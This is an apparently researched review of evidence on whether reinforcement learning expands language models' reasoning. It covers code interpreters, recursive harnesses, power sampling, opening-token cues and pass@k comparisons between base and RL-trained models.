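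For 256 bits, the factor is about one in 10⁷⁷. The proof assumes an idealised function that nobody can compute by hand. But a model could compute a real one, such as the SHA-256 function used in cryptography, by writing out every operation, so the practical obstacle is the length of the trace.

Their second argument is that a written trace grows with every number checked, while a program barely grows. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and one that checks ten billion takes hardly any more. For any token budget, some version of the problem is therefore too long to write out but easy to program, unless there is a shortcut. For example, a formula gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to ten million without a loop. More training on text can teach a model such shortcuts, but it can't remove the limit.

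The results fit the argument. Lin and Xu compared their RL-trained model, which used Python, with Qwen3-8B working in text. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Problems | One attempt: Python | One attempt: text | 256 attempts: Python | 256 attempts: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

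AIME has 30 problems a year, so its differences at 256 attempts amount to two or three problems. The Omni-MATH result is more substantial. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead after 256 attempts. It often used short programs to test a guess before looking for a proof. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise found higher pass@k and shorter solutions after RL with an interpreter, but little improvement in geometry.

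None of this shows that RL took the model beyond the limits of its base model. The proof compares one language model with and without the tool, so a base model gains just as much from an interpreter as its RL-trained counterpart does. In the experiment, the model with Python had also undergone RL training that the text model had not. Qwen3-8B was not tested with Python before that training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of RL.

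### Programs that call the model on pieces of a task

Models can struggle to combine skills within a single prompt. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models examples of two simple operations on words, then asked them to apply both at once. More examples of the single operations generally made the models worse at combining them. A program around the model, often called a harness, can instead make a separate model call for each part of a task.

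*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a harness that stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session and shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to read parts of the text, call a model on them and store the answers. The harness shows the model a short extract of any output, and the model keeps writing code until that code sets a final answer.

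On two tasks that involve nearly every line of a long text, GPT-5 alone scored 44.0 when asked for totals across all the lines and 0.1 when asked to compare lines in pairs. In a harness that let it use Python and call the smaller GPT-5-mini on individual pieces of the text, it scored 56.0 and 58.0. With Python but without those calls, it scored 36.0 and 43.9. Python alone thus produced most of the improvement on pairs, whereas the improvement on totals depended on the calls.

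A harness helps only if the model splits the task sensibly. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts.

| System | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| In the harness | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 93.0 |
| In the harness, with hints on splitting the task | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |

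The harness badly hurt performance on mathematics and computer science problems until people supplied hints on how to divide them, so people did part of the decomposition in the last row.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a different design, in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem and returns only the answer. In either design, each call can look familiar to the model even when the whole task is new. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested whether training can exploit this. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested it on held-out versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model without a harness often earned more reward on the short tasks, but its gains carried over poorly to the long ones. In the recursive harness, scores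 on the long and short versions rose together. Training on one subject also transferred to another that required the same method, for example from matching texts by writing style to matching mathematics problems.

They then used eight harder benchmarks that they had kept out of training. These are the average scores.

| Condition | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
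| In the recursive harness, same weights | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| In the harness, after RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| In the harness, after RL on purpose-built synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| In the harness, after fine-tuning on synthetic solutions | not reported | 58.5 |

The harness raised the newer model's score by 15.6 points without changing its weights, and lowered the older model's by 7.3 points. In the last two rows, the test questions were held out, but the trained model had already practiced the methods they required. Claude Opus 5.5 had studied separate examples from each benchmark, worked out a program that would solve them, and built practice tasks that called for the same program.

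### The model's ability or the system's

One view is that the ability comes from the model. The recursive harness contains no task-specific knowledge, and the model determines how to divide the text and which queries to run on each part. The same harness helped one Qwen model and hurt another, so the difference must come from the weights.

The other answer is that only the whole system has the ability. GPT-5 scored close to zero on comparing pairs without the harness, and Toolformer did no better than GPT-J when its calls were disabled. In the polygon problem, the model reasoned its way to the equation and the program, but the interpreter searched the 10,000 pairs and returned only the total to the model.

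A study can measure the ability of the model or of the whole system built around it, as long as it states which, but the two call for different comparisons between a base model and an RL-trained one. If a study measures the model's ability, both models should work without tools, or both should have the same tools and enough help with the format to make valid calls. If it measures the system's ability, each model should have the set-up that suits it best, and RL should get credit only for what it adds to the best system built on the base model.

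A model's failure to format a tool call correctly can be mistaken for a failure to reason. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60 percent of problems when it makes a valid call and 20 percent when it doesn't. If the base model makes valid calls in 10 percent of its attempts, it scores 24 percent. If RL raises that share to 95 percent and changes nothing else, the score rises to 58 percent. Adding two examples to the base model's prompt might have raised its share of valid calls to 80 percent and its score to 52 percent.

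In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues found that PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of three simpler kinds of prompt. Fine-tuning the models to imitate 3,000 successful examples, without RL, made ReAct the best of the four methods. A test that used only prompts would have badly underestimated how much these models could gain from search.

For the older Qwen model, the apparent benefit of RL depends on the comparison. RL on short tasks raised its average inside the recursive harness from 15.3 to 22.3, but the untrained model had scored 22.6 without the harness. On these benchmarks, RL only made up for the model's difficulty with the harness's format.

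## Drawing reasoning out of models without reinforcement learning

If a base model scores badly because of how it tends to answer, changing how it answers should raise the score without any training. Researchers can change the prompt, the way the software picks tokens, or the first words of the answer. With access to the model's internals, they can also steer its activations. None of these methods changes the weights, so the model already had the ability to solve any problem it then solves reliably, unless the intervention supplied the solution or the skill.

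### Worked examples, voting and other first words

Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, was the earliest of these interventions. In Gao and colleagues' tests that year, Codex's score on GSM8K more than tripled when the examples in its prompt included written steps. Worked examples also show the model the answer format and sometimes a method, so they aren't a clean test of what the model can already do. The instruction "Let's think step by step", which followed within months, gives the model much less information.

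Self-consistency, also from 2022, samples many answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time. Most of its attempts fail, but with enough attempts its most common answer will almost always be right. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 16 times. Voting raised its score from 49.6 to 78.9 percent, while its RL-trained counterpart got 78.5 percent with single answers. Voting uses no answer key, so the right answers' lead over the wrong ones must have come from the base model. But it requires 16 traces per problem and answers short enough to compare.

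Chain-of-thought decoding, from 2024, varies only the first token of an answer. The model continues from each of several likely first tokens, without being asked for steps. Some of the resulting answers contain worked steps that don't appear when the answer starts with the single most likely token.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, took the sharpening view of RL literally. If RL only makes a model's likely answers likelier, then a different way of sampling should have the same effect. Their target is the power distribution:

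> p_power(text) ∝ p(text)^α

Here p is the base model's probability for the whole text, including the trace, and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The earlier formula for ideal RL gives the same distribution if the reward for a text is log p and α = 1 + 1/β. Power sampling therefore targets the distribution that ideal RL would produce if the reward came from the model's confidence instead of a checker.

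Low temperature looks similar, but it sharpens one token at a time and ignores what comes next. One of Karan and Du's examples uses two-letter texts. Rescaled to add up to 1, the probabilities are 0.44 for ab, 0.28 for ba and 0.28 for bb, while aa never occurs. With α = 2, the first letter gets these weights:

| First letter | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.44² = 0.194 |
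| b | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 |

Sampling from the power distribution produces text that starts with "a" 55 percent of the time. Ordinary sampling does so 44 percent of the time, and low-temperature sampling only 38 percent, even though "ab" is the most likely text. The letter "b" has more total probability than "a", but it is split between two continuations.

Ji and colleagues give a version closer to reasoning, in which an imaginary model is asked for 2 + 2. The model makes a plan 40 percent of the time, and when it does, it is right 95 percent of the time. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 55 percent of the time. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71 percent of the time. With α = 4, low temperature raises that to 74 percent and the power distribution raises it to 86 percent. The gain depends on the guesses being split between 4 and 5. If every guess were 5,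 the power distribution would cut accuracy from 38 percent to 14 percent. Sampling from the power distribution can help only where a model's most probable texts tend to be right.

Normalising the power distribution would mean summing over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only ever compares two texts:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
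2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Compute the ratio below, where q is the chance of proposing one version from the other. Keep the new version if the ratio is at least 1. If it is smaller, keep the new version with that probability and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rewrites, then add the next block.

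> ratio = [p(new) ÷ p(old)]^α × q(old | new) ÷ q(new | old)

Suppose the current text in the two-letter example is ba, and the sampler rewrites it from the first letter and gets ab. The ratio is 2, so the sampler always accepts the change. For the reverse move the ratio is one half, so the sampler accepts half the time. If it runs long enough, the sampler will be at ab 55 percent of the time, which matches the probability of ab under the power distribution.

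### How close power sampling comes to RL

Ji and colleagues ran the original sampler and a faster one of their own on three base models. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 49.6 | 36.2 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 69.0 | 36.6 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 67.0 | 78.9 | 46.2 |
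| Power sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6 | 74.8 | 42.4 |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues | 70.8 | 75.8 | 46.4 |
| RL-trained counterpart | 74.0 | 78.5 | 49.2 |

For the two Qwen models, Karan and Du's sampler closes more than 85 percent of the gap between ordinary sampling and RL. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points the sampler gains, so ordinary sampling at temperature 1 was a poor measure of the model's ability. The DeepSeek comparison is less controlled, because that RL-trained model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

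Karan and Du's most striking results are in programming, but they deserve less weight than the others. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, Microsoft's instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini scored 73.2 percent with power sampling, while the version trained with GRPO scored 13.4, down from 21.3 before training. That training used only mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about RL done well. The starting scores are also uncertain. Karan and Du report that Qwen2.5-7B solves 32.9 percent of HumanEval with ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.0 percent for the same model. Such a large gap probably comes from differences in the prompts or in how the graders extracted the code.

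### Making it cheaper

Karan and Du estimate that the rewrites make their sampler generate 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Azizi and colleagues measured 18 to 28 times the usual running time on MATH-500 with the two Qwen2.5 models, because each rewrite has to wait for the one before. Their alternative generates several candidate texts in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the power distribution. When the weights become too uneven, it drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. It took about 1.5 to 1.6 times the usual running time and was slightly more accurate.

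Ji and colleagues go token by token. They prove that the power distribution gives each possible next token this weight:

> weight = p(token)^α × sum of p(continuation)^α over all continuations

For b in the two-letter example, this is 0.56² × (0.5² + 0.5²), the same 0.157 as before. The first factor is the weight b would get from ordinary low-temperature sampling, and the second accounts for what could follow b. There are too many continuations to add up, so their software estimates the sum from eight sampled continuations for each of eight candidates, working in blocks to save time. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 0.22 minutes per MATH-500 problem instead of 2.5.

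Other researchers kept Metropolis–Hastings but chose more carefully where to rewrite. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, and rewriting from there tends to produce the same calculation again. In a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) rewrite from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. These points often mark a choice of method. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also skips blocks in which the model was never very uncertain, and reports running up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler.

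Extra computation could explain some of the gain. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing their sampler with a simpler method that uses about as many tokens to sample separate answers, then keeps the one with the highest average log-probability. Their sampler won all six comparisons when the simpler method used ordinary sampling, and five of six when it used low-temperature sampling. On the 2026 AIME, which is much harder than most of MATH-500, their sampler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score only from 4.8 to 13.1 percent.

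### Two opening tokens

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) reported an intervention that takes far less compute. It fixes the first two tokens of the answer and lets the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token is a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second is "Okay". The full stop is there because the prompt's last sentence doesn't have one, and a base model tends to finish a sentence before doing anything else.

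In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find how many students the school has. When the answer opened with a full stop, a single line break and "Answer", Olmo printed 1002 and stopped. When the answer opened with the cue instead, Olmo worked through the fractions for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251.

Wang and colleagues compared each base model with a version trained by RL directly from it. They used the publicly released RL version of Olmo and trained the Qwen version themselves. These are the percentages of single answers that were correct.

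| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

The prompt for Olmo already asked it to solve the problem step by step, but it often didn't. In a sample of 2,000 answers without a cue, 29 percent opened with a blank line, and 72 percent of those were right. A larger share opened with a single line break, and only 25 percent of those were right. Many of them went straight to "Answer", or restated the problem and never solved it. The base model's score of 42 percent mostly reflected how it usually answered.

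### Could the cue have supplied the skill?

The same two tokens open the answer to every problem, so they can't carry information about any particular solution. The search for them could in principle have smuggled something in, but it used no answer key. Wang and colleagues first listed the 20 openings that the model was most likely to write on 100 training problems. For each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems and measured how far the answers agreed:

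> entropy = −Σ (share of each answer) × log₂(share of each answer)

The entropy is 0 bits if all 16 answers match and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. Olmo averaged 1.46 bits without a cue and 0.44 with the chosen opening. Like self-consistency, this method relies on agreement among answers, but it uses that agreement to choose an opening instead of an answer. Choosing one of 20 candidates takes less than five bits of information, far too little to describe how to do mathematics. When the researchers later scored 500 openings against the correct answers, the best beat the chosen one by only 1.1 points.

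Random openings didn't help. Five random pairs of tokens scored between 27 and 42 percent on MATH-500, while "Let's analyze the problem carefully" reached 67 percent. An automatic prompt optimiser found that opening using feedback on whether answers were right.

A longer answer gives a model more serial computation, and the cue did lengthen answers, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700. But with some other openings, answers were twice as long as the cued ones and scored lower than uncued answers. When Wang and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same length, the cued answers scored higher at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more. Voting over uncued answers could match a single cued answer, but for Olmo this took nine samples and 6.7 times as many tokens.

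### What RL did to the opening

RL alone had produced much the same opening. In Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs, the probability of Olmo's cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and that of Qwen's cue ("Alright,") rose from 0.04 to 0.58. They also had one model begin an answer and another finish it, switching two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening by | Rest by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 |
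| Base | RL-trained | 43.7 |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 75.1 |
| RL-trained | Base | 77.7 |

The RL-trained model's whole gain on these problems comes from the opening of the response. It was hardly better than the base model at continuing from a poor start.

The result is strong, but it concerns a modest amount of RL. The RL runs started from base models, and Qwen's used only the 7,500 training problems of the MATH collection. Olmo's finished versions, which went through several more stages of training, score 92.1 percent (Instruct) and 96.5 percent (Think) on MATH-500, well above any score achieved with the cue. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, the cue gave Olmo only about half of the improvement that RL did, while Qwen with its cue did at least as well as its RL-trained counterpart.

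### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Olmo's developers publish its training data, so Wang and colleagues could search it for the reason the cue works. The mid-training data contains 148,607 reasoning traces written by other models, and 83 percent of them begin with "Okay". To test whether that association mattered, they returned to the checkpoint from before mid-training and ran a shortened version of mid-training on 10 billion tokens. In one copy of the data, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken".

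| Opening word after the blank line | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | Same, with "Okay" also put before short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |

These MATH-500 scores are lower than before because the models had a tenth of the usual mid-training and a tighter limit on answer length. With the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the "Chicken" opening reached 76.9 percent. Given that opening and asked to factor an expression, the model trained on the original data invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and factored it correctly. It still used the word for a bird or a food elsewhere.

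For the last column, the researchers also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question and almost never solved the one it had been given, though it could still solve problems well after "Chicken".

The same thing happened with an instruction. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, asking the model to "Think duck duck goose" gave 16.5 percent on MATH-500, up from 6.4. "Think step by step" gave 14.9. Such a request seems to work as long as the model associates it with the right kind of document, even if the model doesn't understand it.

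Renaming shows what triggers the reasoning but not where it came from, because the edited data still contained every trace with its logic intact. A side experiment on SmolLM3-3B, another open model, addresses that question more directly. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of reasoning traces from 0.55 to 10 percent of a short final training stage, accuracy with the "Okay" opening rose from 19.3 to 25.1 percent. So the traces probably taught the model something as well as giving it a trigger, though 0.55 percent had already had a large effect.

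### What base models have already read

A base model that reasons when given two words had the ability before RL, but the ability may not have come from predicting ordinary human text. Olmo's base model had already been trained on well over a hundred thousand reasoning traces, and mid-training on such material can itself teach a model to reason. If the models that wrote the traces had been trained with RL, then some of the base model's seemingly untrained ability came indirectly from RL.

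Models whose data predate such traces would be a better test, but the evidence from them is patchy. Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024, two months before o1, and Wang and colleagues found no cue that worked on it. It scored 0.5 percent on MATH-500 with their usual prompt, mostly because it gave no answer that the grader could find, and the best opening they tried raised that to 2.0 percent. Four worked examples raised it to 18.7 percent, and adding a cue to the examples lowered the score. These results are consistent with opening cues depending on the model having seen traces that begin the same way. But the model was also weak at these problems, and other researchers have found that RL does little for Llama models either.

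Results from DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model from early 2024, suggest the opposite. Voting raised its MATH-500 score by 10 points, and the faster form of power sampling raised it by about as much. Either gain closes most of the gap to the model's RL-trained counterpart. Another hint comes from Olmo itself. Wang and colleagues report that "Okay" already improved its accuracy before mid-training, when the model had not yet seen that collection of traces. However, recent web pages may contain similar text.

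Models could plausibly have learned some of this reasoning from human writing. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a search for web pages that approach a problem in several ways or check an answer after giving it. Many of the matches were discussion threads in which people proposed approaches, backtracked and corrected one another. The search found examples but didn't measure what a model learns from them.

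The oldest models give the firmest evidence that human text can be enough for simple problems. Codex's jump on school mathematics came in 2022, before there were long synthetic traces to train on. Size alone didn't guarantee such gains. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that OPT and BLOOM, with about 175 billion parameters each, couldn't make use of written steps, while UL2 with 20 billion and a version of Codex with 12 billion could. A popular explanation, which the survey treats as unproven, is that training on program code made the difference. This evidence doesn't extend to competition mathematics. Settling the question there would require training two models that differ only in whether they see synthetic traces, then trying cues and power sampling on both.

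## Comparing models by repeated sampling

A cue or a better sampling method can make a base model solve problems it usually gets wrong. A cruder way to find out what a model can solve is to ask it the same question hundreds of times and see whether any attempt is right. Researchers have compared many base models with their RL-trained counterparts in this way. Given enough attempts, the base model often solves more problems than the RL-trained one, and researchers have long disagreed about what that means.

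### Pass@k and its estimator

Pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the problems in a test, where p is the model's success rate on a single attempt. Nobody knows p, so researchers sample n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

> 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If 2 of 10 attempts are right and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 choices contain no right answer, so the estimate is 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.49, and this shortcut is too low on average. OpenAI researchers introduced the estimator in 2021 to test models that write code. When k equals n, the estimator gives 1 if any attempt was right and 0 otherwise.

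Because RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering coverage, the pass@k curves of the base and RL-trained models can cross. In a hypothetical case with two problems, the base model solves each in 5 percent of attempts, while the RL-trained model solves one in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, pass@k (%) | RL-trained model, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
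| 1 | 5.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 50.0 |
| 14 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| 128 | 99.9 | 50.0 |

### The study by Yue and colleagues

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such crossings in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They posted the paper in April, and it was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS that year. Most of the RL-trained models they tested came from other groups, which had used GRPO or a variant of it.

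| Field | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

In the mathematics experiments, RL training had started directly from base models. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and generated samples at a temperature of 0.6.

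The RL-trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points after 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, two stronger RL-trained models started up to 30 points ahead, but their base models eventually overtook them too. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its RL-trained counterpart solved 19, all of them among the 23.

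Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Five other algorithms gave similar results, though one of them, Reinforce++, had a pass@256 of 69.7, slightly above the base model's. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, but this explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind at large k.

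The researchers read the traces to check whether the base model's rare successes were real solutions. Among the GSM8K problems that each model had solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, the base model had written at least one correct trace for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing any steps. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a correct trace for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

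Their standard for a correct trace seems to have been generous. In one trace they print as an example, the model answers a question about what the 900 residents of a town own. The correct sums are 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2,024 and 437 + 2 × 234 = 905, but the model wrote 1,924 and 805. Both figures are 100 too low, so their difference is still 1,119 and the final answer, 73, is right. The written steps aren't valid, although the method is sound and the model had already abandoned an approach that gave a negative number of residents.

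### Perplexity and the distilled model

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would be likely to write the RL-trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

> perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the text's tokens)

For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from each model. The base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's answers was about as low as on its own more predictable answers. They concluded that the RL-trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

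This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide a decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token raises the answer's perplexity by only about 1.4 percent. The perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never write the answer.

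Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's traces, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. The sampling test can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR as currently practised makes sampling more efficient but "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns", and that the base model bounds what the trained model can do. They suggest that RL could go further with better exploration, more training and repeated interaction with an environment. In their conference slides, they write more cautiously that RL gains "rarely expand" the boundary. They also report a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a stronger model trained purely with RL, which showed the same pattern.

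### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing uniformly at random would have a 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64 percent, chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model might therefore do well at large k just by producing many different numbers.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves crossed in programming too. Many Minerva answers are too complicated to guess. The curves also crossed on AIME after the researchers removed the problems that seemed easy to guess.

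Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, so that an attempt counts only if both the answer and the trace are correct. The estimator otherwise stays the same. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a GRPO variant. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each trace three times.

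The base model caught up again when only the answers were checked. When the trace had to be correct as well, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found valid solutions. RL brought no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. According to its abstract, the version Wen and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 extends the claim to programming.

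One of their examples asks about rhombuses with corners on a hyperbola. The base model correctly noted that a rhombus's diagonals cross at right angles and cut each other in half, then concluded "so ABCD is a square". That doesn't follow, but the model still reached the right answer, 480.

The result depends heavily on the judge. Its instructions list missing steps as errors, which counts against a base model that writes tersely. The judge would probably have rejected the trace about the 900 residents. Checking three times helps only if the judge doesn't repeat the same mistake. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is fallible, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The AIME comparison is good evidence that some of the base model's late successes were luck, but it doesn't give a reliable count of them.

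They also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though the checker evaluates only answers. Suppose a share s of the traces is correct, and that a correct trace leads to the right answer with probability α and a flawed one with a lower probability β. In a large group, the average advantages are

> correct traces: (1 − s)(α − β) ÷ σ
>
> flawed traces: −s(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With s = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so training makes correct traces more common. If flawed traces led to right answers more often than correct ones, the signs would reverse. The proof is compatible with either side of the dispute. It explains why a trained model reasons correctly more often, but not how it would come to solve a problem for which the base model never writes a correct trace.

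### Longer training and problems the base model never solves

Another objection is that most of these RL runs were too short and too narrow. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and others, reports that after prolonged training, a model solved problems that its starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. The group also acknowledged some decline in pass@k.

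More training on the same problems doesn't seem to help. In Yue's GRPO run, pass@256 kept falling as training continued. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same decline when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. If *ProRL* is right, the variety of problems probably matters as much as the length of training.

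In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a test for claims of this kind. They started with 53,682 mathematics problems and removed those whose answers were hard to grade. From a sample of the rest, they kept the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model failed 16 times and a much stronger model could solve. They then gave 11 starting models 1,024 attempts at each problem, and there were 41 problems that none of the models solved. *ProRL*'s released model did poorly on the benchmark even with 1,024 attempts, as did other RL-trained models of similar size. The benchmark contains only school-level competition mathematics, so *ProRL*'s results on other kinds of problem may still hold.

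Zero successes in 1,024 attempts does not prove that the base model cannot solve a problem, because its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36 percent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and a 64 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in a second run of the same length. Studies that credit RL with newly solved problems should therefore sample the base model again as a control.

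### Which problems the model trains on

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary RL could hardly raise pass@256 even if it taught the model something new. With eight attempts per problem, GRPO learns only from problems that the model solves at least once. A problem with a success rate of one in eight is already almost certain to yield a right answer within 256 attempts. For a small rise in p, the gain in pass@k is proportional to

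> k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1 percent, and practically zero when p is 12.5 percent. Most updates can barely raise pass@256, but they can lower it by concentrating the model on fewer approaches.

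Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems during ordinary RL. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. A fall in the total number of solvable problems therefore doesn't show that training added nothing. They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so they gave every wrong attempt a negative score, which pushes the model away from the answers it keeps repeating. On difficult tests, this raised pass@256 above the base model's.

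Their full method gives most of the weight to unsolved problems. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
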